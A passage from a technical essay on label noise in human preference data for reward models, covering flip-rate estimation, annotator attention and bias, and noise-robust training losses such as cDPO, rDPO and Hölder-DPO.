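Random order would not help with the annotator who favors A. If the annotator favors A in either position, the error rates by position are both 0.27, and the noise transition matrix looks symmetric. Using this matrix to correct the labels would increase the error. For a reward model whose only input is which model wrote each response, the correction raises A's recorded share from 0.67 to (0.67 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.87, although the clean share is 0.40.

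Randomizing the order of the responses turns position bias into a constant flip rate, but a bias toward longer responses, a certain style or a certain source remains as noise that depends on the pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such noise, giving the example that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar responses than distinct ones. Correcting for this noise requires a model of how the flip rate depends on features of the pair.

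Some of these biases can't be detected from how well the model fits. Xing (2026) points out in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers can act like a bonus added to a response's score. The Bradley-Terry model fits such choices perfectly by including the bonus in the reward. Suppose annotators add 1 to the score of whichever response is longer. If the longer response is worse by 0.5, 62% of them will choose it, compared with 38% without the bonus. Their comparisons can't be distinguished from those of people who value length.

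### How a flip rate resembles a smaller reward gap

With both error rates set to ε, the transition equation for reviews gives the recorded share favoring the first response as

q = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε.

The clean probability is close to 0 or 1 less often for preferences than for reviews, because most film reviews are clearly positive or negative, whereas many pairs of responses are close in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a simulation in which the Bradley-Terry model alone made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless counterparts. The simulation included no labeling mistakes, so the flip rate was zero, but counting every vote for the lower-scoring response as an error would have given a rate of about one in three.

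Annotators can also differ in overall consistency. A common way to simulate this is to divide every reward gap by a temperature T. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every gap, so that a pair labeled correctly 90% of the time drops to 75%. Comparisons cannot separate the temperature from the scale of the rewards. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) avoids this problem by requiring the weights in its reward function to sum to 1, which keeps the temperature separate. An ordinary reward model has no such constraint, so the temperature affects the scale of its scores.

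Slips shrink the apparent gaps too, but not all in the same proportion. The apparent gap is the log-odds of the recorded share, log(q / (1 − q)), which is the gap a Bradley-Terry model would need to match that share. The table shows the apparent gaps when ε = 0.1. The last column shows what the shares would be if nobody slipped and every gap shrank to 0.776 of its size, the factor that gives the same share as the slips do at a gap of 1.

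| Clean gap | Share with 10% flips | Apparent gap | Share with no flips and smaller gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.40 | 0.596 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 0.825 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 0.957 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 2.19 | 0.998 |

Label flips and a higher temperature are almost indistinguishable up to a gap of about 1, because flips multiply small gaps by about 1 − 2ε, as a higher temperature would. At large gaps, a higher temperature still lets the share of labels favoring the better response approach 1, whereas flips hold it below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the apparent gap can never exceed log 9, or 2.20, so a clean gap of 8 looks hardly larger than one of 4.

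Early work on learning from human preferences already assumed a ceiling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, reasoning that people make some errors however large the difference. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5% and a ceiling of 95%. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper doesn't explain the choice of 10%, and tests a version that learns the figure from the data. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated annotators, has separate settings for the two effects, one that scales the gaps and another that reverses a choice with a fixed probability.

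### Pairs with an obvious winner

Pairs near the ceiling can serve as anchor points. If one response is so much better that σ(Δ) is practically 1, every vote for the other response is a slip, and the share of such votes estimates ε. The pairs can all be different, and each needs only one label. With 400 pairs and a true flip rate of 0.1, the standard error is 0.015. Because swapping leaves only one rate to estimate, one group of anchor pairs is enough, whereas reviews need an anchor for each class.

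Researchers who study perception face the same problem when participants stop paying attention. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that a participant who guesses on 5% of trials will level off at 97.5% correct, so researchers can use that level to estimate the rate of lapses. They can also mix in "catch trials", in which the stimulus is very easy to detect.

Even the easiest items may not be easy enough. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only at the level where performance flattens out, because errors on the easiest stimuli in an experiment can also come from poor perception. The same applies to anchor pairs. In the earlier example of slips, the flip rate was 10%, but 14% of recorded labels went against the favored response. A developer who took 0.14 for the flip rate would estimate a clean gap of 2 as 2.5. To keep the overestimate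 of the flip rate below one percentage point, the anchor pairs need gaps of at least 4.4.

Gaps that large may be rare in practice. In the usual setup that Sun and colleagues describe, both responses come from the same language model, so they are often of similar quality. A developer could construct anchor pairs instead, for example by pairing a correct answer with an answer to a different question.

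The economics paper *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) argues that trade-offs make options hard to compare. A phone plan that costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte is easy to compare with one that costs $10.95 plus $4.45, because its data is a dollar cheaper per gigabyte and its monthly fee is only five cents higher. A plan at $32 plus $1.60 is much harder to compare with the $10.95 plan, because which is cheaper depends on how much data one uses. When people in the experiments saw the same problem twice, they were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently if its trade-offs were the hardest rather than the easiest. The closeness of the options did not fully explain this difference. A good anchor pair should therefore have one response that is at least as good as the other in every respect, including accuracy, relevance and length.

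The same finding is a reason to be careful about applying the estimate elsewhere. If trade-offs cause additional errors, annotators will err less often on anchor pairs than on ordinary ones, and the estimate will be too low for the rest of the dataset.

Agreement between annotators puts an upper limit on the flip rate ε. If two people label a pair independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Since q lies between ε and 1 − ε, this is at most (1 − ε)² + ε². In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which implies a flip rate of at most 11% on those pairs. The true rate could be far lower, because close calls also reduce agreement. It could be higher only if the researchers tended to make the same mistakes.

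### Reward gaps that should add up

Anchor pairs are not strictly necessary, because the Bradley-Terry model also requires reward gaps to add up. If response A's reward exceeds B's by 2 and B's exceeds C's by 2, A's must exceed C's by 4. Label flips break this pattern. With a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the apparent gap is 1.42 between A and B and between B and C, which sums to about 2.8, but the apparent gap between A and C is only 2.05. One can therefore estimate the flip rate by trying different values, correcting the recorded shares for each, and finding the value at which the gaps add up.

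| Assumed flip rate | Corrected A–B gap plus B–C gap | Corrected A–C gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.83 | 2.05 |
| 0.05 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 0.10 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.11 | 4.19 | 5.17 |

Only ε = 0.1 works, so under these assumptions the flip rate is identifiable without trusted labels or an obvious winner. But the gaps must not be zero. If A and B were equally good, A–C and B–C would have the same recorded share, and every flip rate low enough to fit that share would satisfy the equation. The solution also assumes ε is below one half, since reversing every score and replacing ε with 1 − ε would produce the same shares.

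Large gaps make the mismatch easier to detect here as well. With about 150 labels on each of the three pairs, the mismatch of 0.78 in the comparison above would be twice its standard error. If the gaps were 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the mismatch would be only 0.018, and reaching the same ratio would take about 160,000 labels per pair.

Preference datasets rarely contain such triangles. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to infer the response's score from features it shares with other responses. Any estimate of ε then depends on the reward model generalizing correctly. Rankings like those collected for InstructGPT do contain triangles, but the comparisons in each triangle come from one person's ordering, so they are always consistent and don't show how three independent labels would behave.

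The method also fails if the Bradley-Terry form is wrong. Sun and colleagues derive this form from a model in which each annotator judges the quality of both responses with some personal error and picks the one that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function. They attribute the preference for the logistic curve to its better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

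The choice of curve affects the estimate. If the Thurstone model were true, with gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a flip rate of 0.1, requiring the log-odds to add up would give ε = 0.084, which is close to the true rate. The error is larger with a Cauchy curve, which would result if annotators occasionally misjudged quality by a very wide margin. Without any flips, this curve gives shares of 0.75 at a gap of 1 and 0.85 at a gap of 2, and the same procedure would give an estimated flip rate of 0.11.

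Adding responses lets us check the assumptions. Three responses give three recorded shares and three unknowns (two gaps and the flip rate), so the shares can usually be fitted even if the assumptions are wrong. Four responses give six shares and only four unknowns. If no single flip rate fits all six shares, either the curve is wrong or the flip rate varies.

Even a perfect fit doesn't show that the flips are mistakes. Suppose nobody slips, but 10% of annotators have exactly the opposite preferences to everyone else. The recorded share is then 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.1σ(−Δ) = 0.8σ(Δ) + 0.1, the same as with a flip rate of 0.1. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a population has two types of people, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons of five or more items almost always determine both sets of scores. The theorem allows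 for exceptions with zero probability, and exactly reversed scores are such a special case that it doesn't settle whether they are among them. Even knowing both sets of scores would not reveal whether the reversed set comes from a minority of annotators or from occasional carelessness.

Being able to recover a model's parameters in theory doesn't guarantee recovering them from real data either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits a model with several sets of scores and tests it on simulated data with known parameters. The method recovered the parameters in most settings but failed when noise dominated and when there were many very similar sets of scores.

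When the Bradley-Terry form doesn't hold, training still produces scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the fit is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the recorded preferences, weighting each pair by how often it appears. The same annotators would therefore produce different scores if the mix of pairs changed. In the example with three responses and equal numbers of labels per pair, a reward model that ignores flips would fit gaps of 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4. It would predict 0.77 for the two nearer pairs and 0.92 for the farthest, compared with recorded shares of 0.80 and 0.89, so it would be miscalibrated even against the noisy labels.

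### When attention varies from pair to pair

So far the flip rate has been the same for every pair. Xing considers what happens when annotators examine some pairs more carefully than others. In this model, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

d + kΔ,

where k measures how much attention the annotator pays to the difference in quality, and d is a default that operates regardless of quality, such as a preference for whichever response looks more polished. Both can vary from pair to pair.

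An even split can now mean that the responses are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw few annotators notice, such as a false claim in a fluent paragraph. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. Xing argues that the second case is more dangerous for alignment, because a hurried annotator would miss subtle misbehavior.

Comparisons alone cannot separate these explanations. Suppose 73% of annotators choose the first response, so the log-odds are 1. The clean gap may be 1 with full attention (k = 1), or 4 with a quarter of the attention. It may even be −1, if a default of 2 in favor of the first response outweighs it. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the recorded shares exactly. If the defaults are all zero, the shares are enough to tell which response in each pair is better, but not by how much.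 Neither more labels of the same kind nor a larger reward model would help.

This model can reproduce the effect of a constant flip rate. In the earlier table with ε = 0.1, the apparent gaps are 0.78, 0.71, 0.51 and 0.27 times the clean gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Annotators who never slipped but whose attention varied in those proportions would produce the same labels. The fact that gaps add up was enough to identify the flip rate only under the assumptions that ε was the same for every pair and that nothing else distorted the choices. A developer has to defend those assumptions about annotators on other grounds.

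Uneven attention can also lead to fitted scores that rank responses in the wrong order, even when most annotators prefer the better response in every pair. In an example of Xing's, A, B and C have clean rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the log-odds of preferring the better response are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C, and 2 for B over C, where the difference is easiest to see, then with equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because annotators prefer B to C much more consistently than they prefer A to either.

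A dataset can at least show that something like this is happening. Xing proves that a single score per response can explain the data exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. In this example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2. Xing applied the test to Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers from different language models, and treated each model as an item with one score. After removing ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each model had a single score. Only 0.8% of the simulations had a share of 4.2% or more.

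The departure is real but small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Its cause is also unclear. Xing notes that pooling votes across prompts and voters could produce cycles even if every voter paid attention. A constant flip rate could also produce them, since the apparent gaps of 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05 leave a remainder of 0.78 when summed around the cycle.

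Separating attention from quality therefore requires another kind of data, and Xing recommends recording response times and other measures of effort. In a supporting experiment, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, with the average falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps. Judging text may be different, since long responses take longer to read even when the choice is obvious.

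*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result. It models a person as accumulating evidence until it reaches a boundary, then choosing. If all annotators share the same boundary, choices and response times together determine the population's average preference, but choices alone do not. A shared boundary is a strong assumption because some annotators are more cautious than others, and the same annotator may become less cautious during the day.

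A more direct approach is to increase annotators' attention and see whether the labels change. A developer could take pairs on which annotators split 55 to 45 and have a sample relabeled with more time and help checking facts. If the split moves to 85 to 15, the first annotators missed something. If it stays the same, the responses are probably close. Collecting more labels under the original conditions would only measure the 55% more precisely.

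## One flip rate for the whole dataset

The simplest way to correct preference labels is to assume that every pair has the same flip rate ε. A developer can estimate ε from how often annotators agree, from how many labels a model assigns low probability, by fitting rewards and flips together, or by carefully relabeling a sample. These methods can give very different estimates for the same data, mainly because they define errors differently.

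### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators label the same pairs, and each picks the worse response with probability e, independently of the other. They agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 73%, about the level of InstructGPT's labelers, gives e = 0.16.

That 16% includes close calls as well as slips. If nobody slipped and every pair had a reward gap of 1.65, annotators would also agree 73% of the time. The flip rate ε could therefore be anything from 0 to 16%.

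Even as an estimate of e, 16% is too low if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose annotators never err on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They disagree on half of the hard pairs, or 27% of all pairs, so agreement is again 73%, but their average error rate is 27% rather than 16%. This is the highest average that 73% agreement allows if annotators err independently and do no worse than chance on any pair.

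Independence is the least plausible of these assumptions. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*. Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of band structures (diagrams of the energies electrons can have in a crystal) and picked the one with the flatter band in each pair. A formula called the bandwidth score gave a reference answer for each pair. If two experts voted against that answer at rates e₁ and e₂, independently of each other, they would disagree on a fraction e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) of comparisons. The actual disagreement was lower than this for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts.

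That count is not conclusive, because experts who find the same comparisons hard will make mistakes on the same ones. Okabe and colleagues simulated experts whose disagreement with the score depended only on difficulty, and 4–9% of the simulations reached 44 out of 45. The size of the shortfall is better evidence. Among comparisons of similar difficulty, as measured by the gap in bandwidth score, the experts disagreed 7.5 percentage points less than they would have if their errors were independent. The shortfall averaged 3.6 points in the simulations, and none of the 400 reached 7.5. The experts apparently shared a criterion that the formula lacks. GPT-5.4, which had no information about the score, also agreed with the expert majority in 25 of the 27 comparisons where that majority and the score conflicted.

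This result limits what we can learn about errors from agreement. Two experts agreed on 86.5% of comparisons on average, which the formula converts to an error rate of 7%. In a larger set of expert votes, 21% went against the bandwidth score. If the score is the right standard, the agreement method would miss about two thirds of the errors. The agreement rate would be the same if the experts' shared criterion were right instead, even though most of those votes would then not be errors. Labelers who share a liking for long or confident answers would likewise agree more often when comparing text, whether or not that preference counts as a mistake.

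### Flagging implausible labels

Another approach is to train a model on the labels, flag the labels its predictions contradict, and treat the flagged share as the error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on five datasets with Cleanlab, the software package for confident learning.

| Dataset | Annotators | Labels checked | Flagged |
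|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains choices between two assistant replies, while SHP infers preferences from Reddit votes. If SHP's flip rate were 47.77%, its labels would be little better than random.

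A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels limits how high the average flip rate can be. If a pair's flip rate ε is below one half, neither response can receive more than a fraction 1 − ε of the recorded votes. A model that has not seen the label therefore cannot match it more often than that, whichever response it favors. If the model's average accuracy on held-out labels is A, the average flip rate is at most 1 − A.

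A flip rate of 38.97% would limit every model to 61.0% accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF labels, and a rate of 47.77% would limit it to 52.2% on SHP. One reward model that clearly exceeds the limit is enough to reject the estimate. With 2,000 held-out pairs, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so 55% accuracy on SHP would be good evidence against the 47.77% estimate.

Falling short of the limit would prove little, since the model may be poor. Okabe and colleagues trained a model on crystal comparisons in which a computed vibration frequency determined every label, so none were flipped. The model still got 5.4% of held-out pairs wrong, so the bound would have allowed a flip rate of up to 5.4%. The bound also doesn't cover mistakes that most annotators make, because a reward model learns those from the training labels and then predicts them correctly in the held-out ones.

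The two high figures may reflect how Cleanlab works more than how often labelers make mistakes. Cleanlab assigns each example to a class, and Pan and colleagues model each response separately. For HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, they can split numerical ratings into high and low. HH-RLHF and SHP contain choices between responses, for which the natural classes would be "chosen" and "rejected". But whether a response is chosen depends on the alternative, since a mediocre answer would be chosen over a bad one but not over a good one.

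Confident learning can report a 17% error rate for a dataset with no labeling errors. Suppose people always choose the better response, and a classifier knows each response's exact quality percentile. A response at the 30th percentile then has a 30% chance of being chosen. The classifier gives chosen responses an average probability of two thirds, which confident learning uses as its threshold. It would therefore treat a chosen response from the bottom third, or a rejected response from the top third, as mislabeled. These make up one sixth of the labels it counts.

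A weaker classifier raises the figure further. If all its predictions are close to 0.5, the thresholds are too, and confident learning flags nearly every label that contradicts the classifier's guess. The flagged share is then roughly 1 − A, where A is the classifier's accuracy. A classifier that can hardly predict the labels should therefore give a result near 48%, which is at best an upper limit on the flip rate.

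### Fitting the flip rate together with the reward

Joint fitting estimates the rewards and the flip rate together, choosing the values that best predict the labels under the earlier equation q = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε. In principle, this can separate labeling mistakes from disagreement over responses with similar rewards, because only votes for the lower-reward response that persist at large reward gaps raise the estimate of ε.

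A flexible reward model can memorize the flipped labels, which leaves nothing for ε to explain. Okabe and colleagues therefore trained their reward model on four fifths of the comparisons, froze it, and estimated ε on the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. A model that has nearly memorized its training data also tends to be overconfident on new pairs. To correct for this, they estimated ε together with a scale s that multiplies every gap.

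Suppose the true flip rate is 0.05 and the model's gaps are twice as large as they should be. The table shows how often held-out labels would match the model's pick, and which flip rate would explain each match rate.

| Model's gap | Held-out labels matching the model | Flip rate needed without rescaling | Flip rate needed with s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
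| 6 | 91% | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Without rescaling, no single flip rate fits all three rows. Any compromise rate is too high because part of it reflects the model's overconfidence rather than annotator error.

Okabe and colleagues estimated a flip rate of 5.0% for 3,504 expert labels, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The clean label is the choice an expert would make under the fitted reward, not the answer from the bandwidth score. Flips at this rate are far too rare to explain why 21% of votes went against the bandwidth score. The real uncertainty is wider than the interval, because the calculation holds the reward model fixed and assumes that comparisons sharing a crystal are independent.

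They also tested the estimator on 2,714 comparisons labeled by the bandwidth score, after flipping a known share of the labels at random. With 0%, 5%, 10% and 20% flipped, the estimates were 1.6%, 3.5%, 9.5% and 27.8%. The estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true rate at the three lower rates, but 7.8 points too high at 20%.

The quality of the reward gaps made a much bigger difference. When Okabe and colleagues replaced them with a noisier approximation that is common in training image and crystal generators, the estimate for the unflipped labels rose from 1.6% to 21%. For the expert labels, it would have been 20% instead of 5%. An inaccurate reward model therefore inflates the estimate, because its errors look like annotator mistakes. Text is harder to judge than what this reward model had to score, so a developer should flip some labels deliberately and check that the estimate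 changes as it should before relying on it.

### A robust score and what it counts as noise

Okabe and colleagues also replaced the logarithmic loss with a Hölder score, so that a few badly predicted labels could not dominate the fit. At their setting, the loss for a label the model gives a 1% chance is 3.2 instead of 4.6, and the loss for any label is at most 4.3.

The idea comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025), which introduced Hölder-DPO, a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, by treating β log(π / π_ref) as each response's score. Hölder-DPO multiplies each label's influence on training by p^γ, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice and γ is a setting, usually 2. Labels with p near zero therefore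 have almost no influence.

Hölder-DPO has no flip rate in its model of the labels. It estimates one afterwards, with a formula that simplifies to

ε̂ = 1 − mean(p) × mean(p^γ) / mean(p^(1+γ)).

If the trained model gives the same high probability to 75% of the recorded choices and almost zero to the rest, the formula correctly gives a flip rate of 0.25. Fujisawa and colleagues assume that a well-trained model gives flipped labels almost zero probability, as in this example.

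Close calls violate that assumption. Suppose that in every pair, 80% of people prefer the same response, nobody mislabels their preference, and the model has learned these proportions exactly. Then p is 0.8 for 80% of the labels and 0.2 for the other 20%. With γ = 2, the formula gives a flip rate of 0.14, although the true rate is zero.

Fujisawa and colleagues estimated a flip rate of about 0.25 for HH-RLHF. Among the examples the method would remove, they found many harmful requests for which both responses gave the requested information. A developer would want neither response, so these look more like pairs with no good answer than labeling mistakes. The estimate can also be too low. On generated film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it was 0.24 at γ = 2 and 0.44 at γ = 8. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites other reports of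 more than 25% noise in HH-RLHF, but its own analysis treats random flips and uncertain preferences as two kinds of noise, and a single percentage could refer to either.

Removing doubtful labels can still help when they are not accidental errors, so a filter can be useful even if it gets the flip rate wrong. Every training method that Fujisawa and colleagues tried on HH-RLHF did better after they removed the labels that Hölder-DPO picked out.

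### Relabeling a random sample

A developer can also ask careful annotators to relabel a random sample. Simply counting how many labels they reverse would overestimate the flip rate, because two careful people can disagree about a close call. Having two auditors judge each pair solves this problem. Let V be the rate at which the auditors disagree with each other, and D the rate at which an auditor disagrees with the original label. If the auditors never slip and have the same range of preferences as the original annotators, then

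D = V + (1 − 2V)ε, so ε = (D − V) / (1 − 2V).

If auditors disagree with each other on 20% of pairs and with the original labels on 26%, the flip rate is 0.06 / 0.6 = 10%. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error would be about two percentage points.

The auditors have to be more careful than the annotators. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with the labelers more often than with one another, so the formula would give a flip rate of −9%. Auditors need more time per pair and help checking facts. With both, they can also find mistakes that the original annotators shared, which agreement rates and held-out accuracy cannot reveal.

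### Putting the flip rate into the loss

A developer can use an estimate of ε in several ways. Most of the research on these losses uses DPO, but Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) point out in *Provably Robust DPO* that the same correction works for a reward model. In the table, p = σ(Δ) is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. The pull is how strongly the label pushes the model toward a larger gap in favor of that choice, and a negative pull pushes it toward a smaller gap.

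| Loss | Formula | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log p | 1 − p |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p) | 1 − p − ε |
| Unbiased (rDPO) | [−(1 − ε) log p + ε log(1 − p)] / (1 − 2ε) | 1 − p + ε / (1 − 2ε) |
| Forward-corrected | −log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε] |
| Sigmoid (SymPO) | 1 − p | p(1 − p) |

Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury and colleagues, amounts to backward correction with equal error rates. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) derives the pull of the forward-corrected loss. SymPO, from Nishimori and colleagues, uses symmetric losses, including the sigmoid loss, which doesn't depend on ε.

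With ε = 0.1, the pulls are as follows.

| p | Ordinary | cDPO | rDPO | Forward | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a label to which the model assigns a probability near zero. Under the forward-corrected and sigmoid losses, such a label has almost no effect on training. This helps if the model is right, because the label is then probably a flip. If the model is wrong, as it may be early in training, these losses correct the model slowly.

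The unbiased loss pushes the model toward every label, flipped or not, more strongly than the ordinary loss does. Because correct labels outnumber flipped ones, the extra pushes add up to the right correction on average, but they also make training noisier. To guarantee the same performance as without flips, Chowdhury and colleagues' method needs 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, where ε is the flip rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%.

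The losses also lead to different final probabilities. In the earlier pair, 95% of clean labels favor one response, and a 10% flip rate reduces the recorded share to 86%. With unlimited data, the ordinary loss settles at 0.86, while the unbiased and forward-corrected losses both recover 0.95. Label smoothing moves the prediction further from 0.95, to 0.8 × 0.86 + 0.1 = 0.79, as if the labels had been flipped a second time.

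Label smoothing makes more sense as protection against memorizing. Most pairs have only one label, so the ordinary loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9, which is a gap of 2.2, and rises if the gap widens further.

With the sigmoid loss, by contrast, the average loss keeps falling as p approaches 1 whenever more than half the labels favor a response, so a 55% majority and a 95% majority both produce unlimited confidence. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses recover only the ranking of responses. A developer who wants to use σ(Δ) as a probability would have to recalibrate it separately.

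### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

The next table shows the final probability for the same pair when the developer assumes different flip rates. The true flip rate is 0.10 and the clean share is 0.95.

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO and forward correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | No finite gap |

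With rDPO and forward correction, an estimated flip rate that is too low still removes part of the distortion. An estimate that is too high overcorrects. If the true flip rate is 10% and 95% of clean labels favor one response, assuming a flip rate of 13% raises that 95% to 99%. At 14% or above there is no solution, because only 14% of the recorded labels go against the majority and the assumed flips alone would account for at least that many. Close pairs are less sensitive. If 60% of clean labels favor one response, 58% of recorded labels do, and assuming a flip rate of 20% gives 63%.

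The two corrections behave differently when there is no solution. With an assumed rate of 0.20 and p close to 1, each label for the majority response under rDPO pushes the gap wider with a strength of 0.33, and each label against it pushes the gap narrower with a strength of 1.33. Since the labels split 86 to 14, the net push averages 0.10 per label toward a wider gap, and it doesn't shrink as the gap grows. Under forward correction, the push shrinks toward zero as p approaches 1, so the gap grows more and more slowly. Forward correction is therefore safer when the flip rate is uncertain, and a low guess is safer than a high one. Using Cleanlab's figure of 39% for HH-RLHF would push the reward model toward certainty wherever more than 61% of labels agree.

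Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the flip rate is known, and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice. The better criterion for tuning is the probability that the model assigns to held-out labels after adding the assumed flips back in, since this probability depends on the flip rate. Accuracy on held-out labels is a poor guide because changing a constant flip rate barely alters which response the model ranks higher.

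### Results with known flips

Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model write film reviews and used a sentiment classifier's ratings as the clean standard. They then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average rating was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched training on clean labels. They also trained separate reward models and optimized a policy against each. The policies' average ratings were 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.94 with the unbiased loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

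Later tests have been less favorable to rDPO. Nishimori and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and, separately, on 20,000 from UltraFeedback. They treated the original labels as clean, flipped a known share of them, and gave rDPO that share. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's responses that GPT-4o-mini judged more helpful than reference responses. ROPO is another robust method, but the experiment used only its loss, which mixes the ordinary and sigmoid losses.

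| Loss | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

Knowing the flip rate gave rDPO no visible advantage over DPO. Fujisawa and colleagues got a similar result on multilingual conversations with 40% of labels flipped. An eight-billion-parameter model won 57.4% of comparisons when trained with rDPO, 58.0% with DPO and 63.1% with Hölder-DPO. The three methods ranked in the same order on a larger model.

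This is likely because win rates depend mostly on the ranking, which a constant flip rate doesn't change. Im and Li prove that if preferences are clearly separated and there is enough data, ranking errors stay rare even at high flip rates. Flips do more damage when a model sees the same labels many times and memorizes them, but the language models had made only one pass through the comparisons. Nishimori and colleagues trained small reward models for 100 passes over 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit has the higher reward. With 20% of labels flipped, the model trained with the ordinary loss picked the larger digit in 73.9% of test pairs, compared with 85.6% for the one trained with the sigmoid loss.

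The added flips may not explain all of the sigmoid loss's lead, since it beat DPO by three points on UltraFeedback before any were added. It may cope better with errors already in the dataset, or it may suit this kind of training. Existing errors would also make the flip rate given to rDPO slightly wrong. If 10% of the original labels were already reversed, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the total reversed to 34%.

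## Flip rates that vary from pair to pair

A constant flip rate below one half never reverses the majority on a pair, but people who compare texts are unlikely to err at the same rate on every pair. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to move an appointment to 10 AM. One response does so and the other moves it to 2 PM, and almost any annotator will notice. A false date in the middle of a long, fluent answer is much easier to miss. The paper contrasts the appointment example with a pair in which one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy. Annotators may well split over that pair too, but much of the split would come from differences in what they value, not from flips.

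### The cost of assuming one rate

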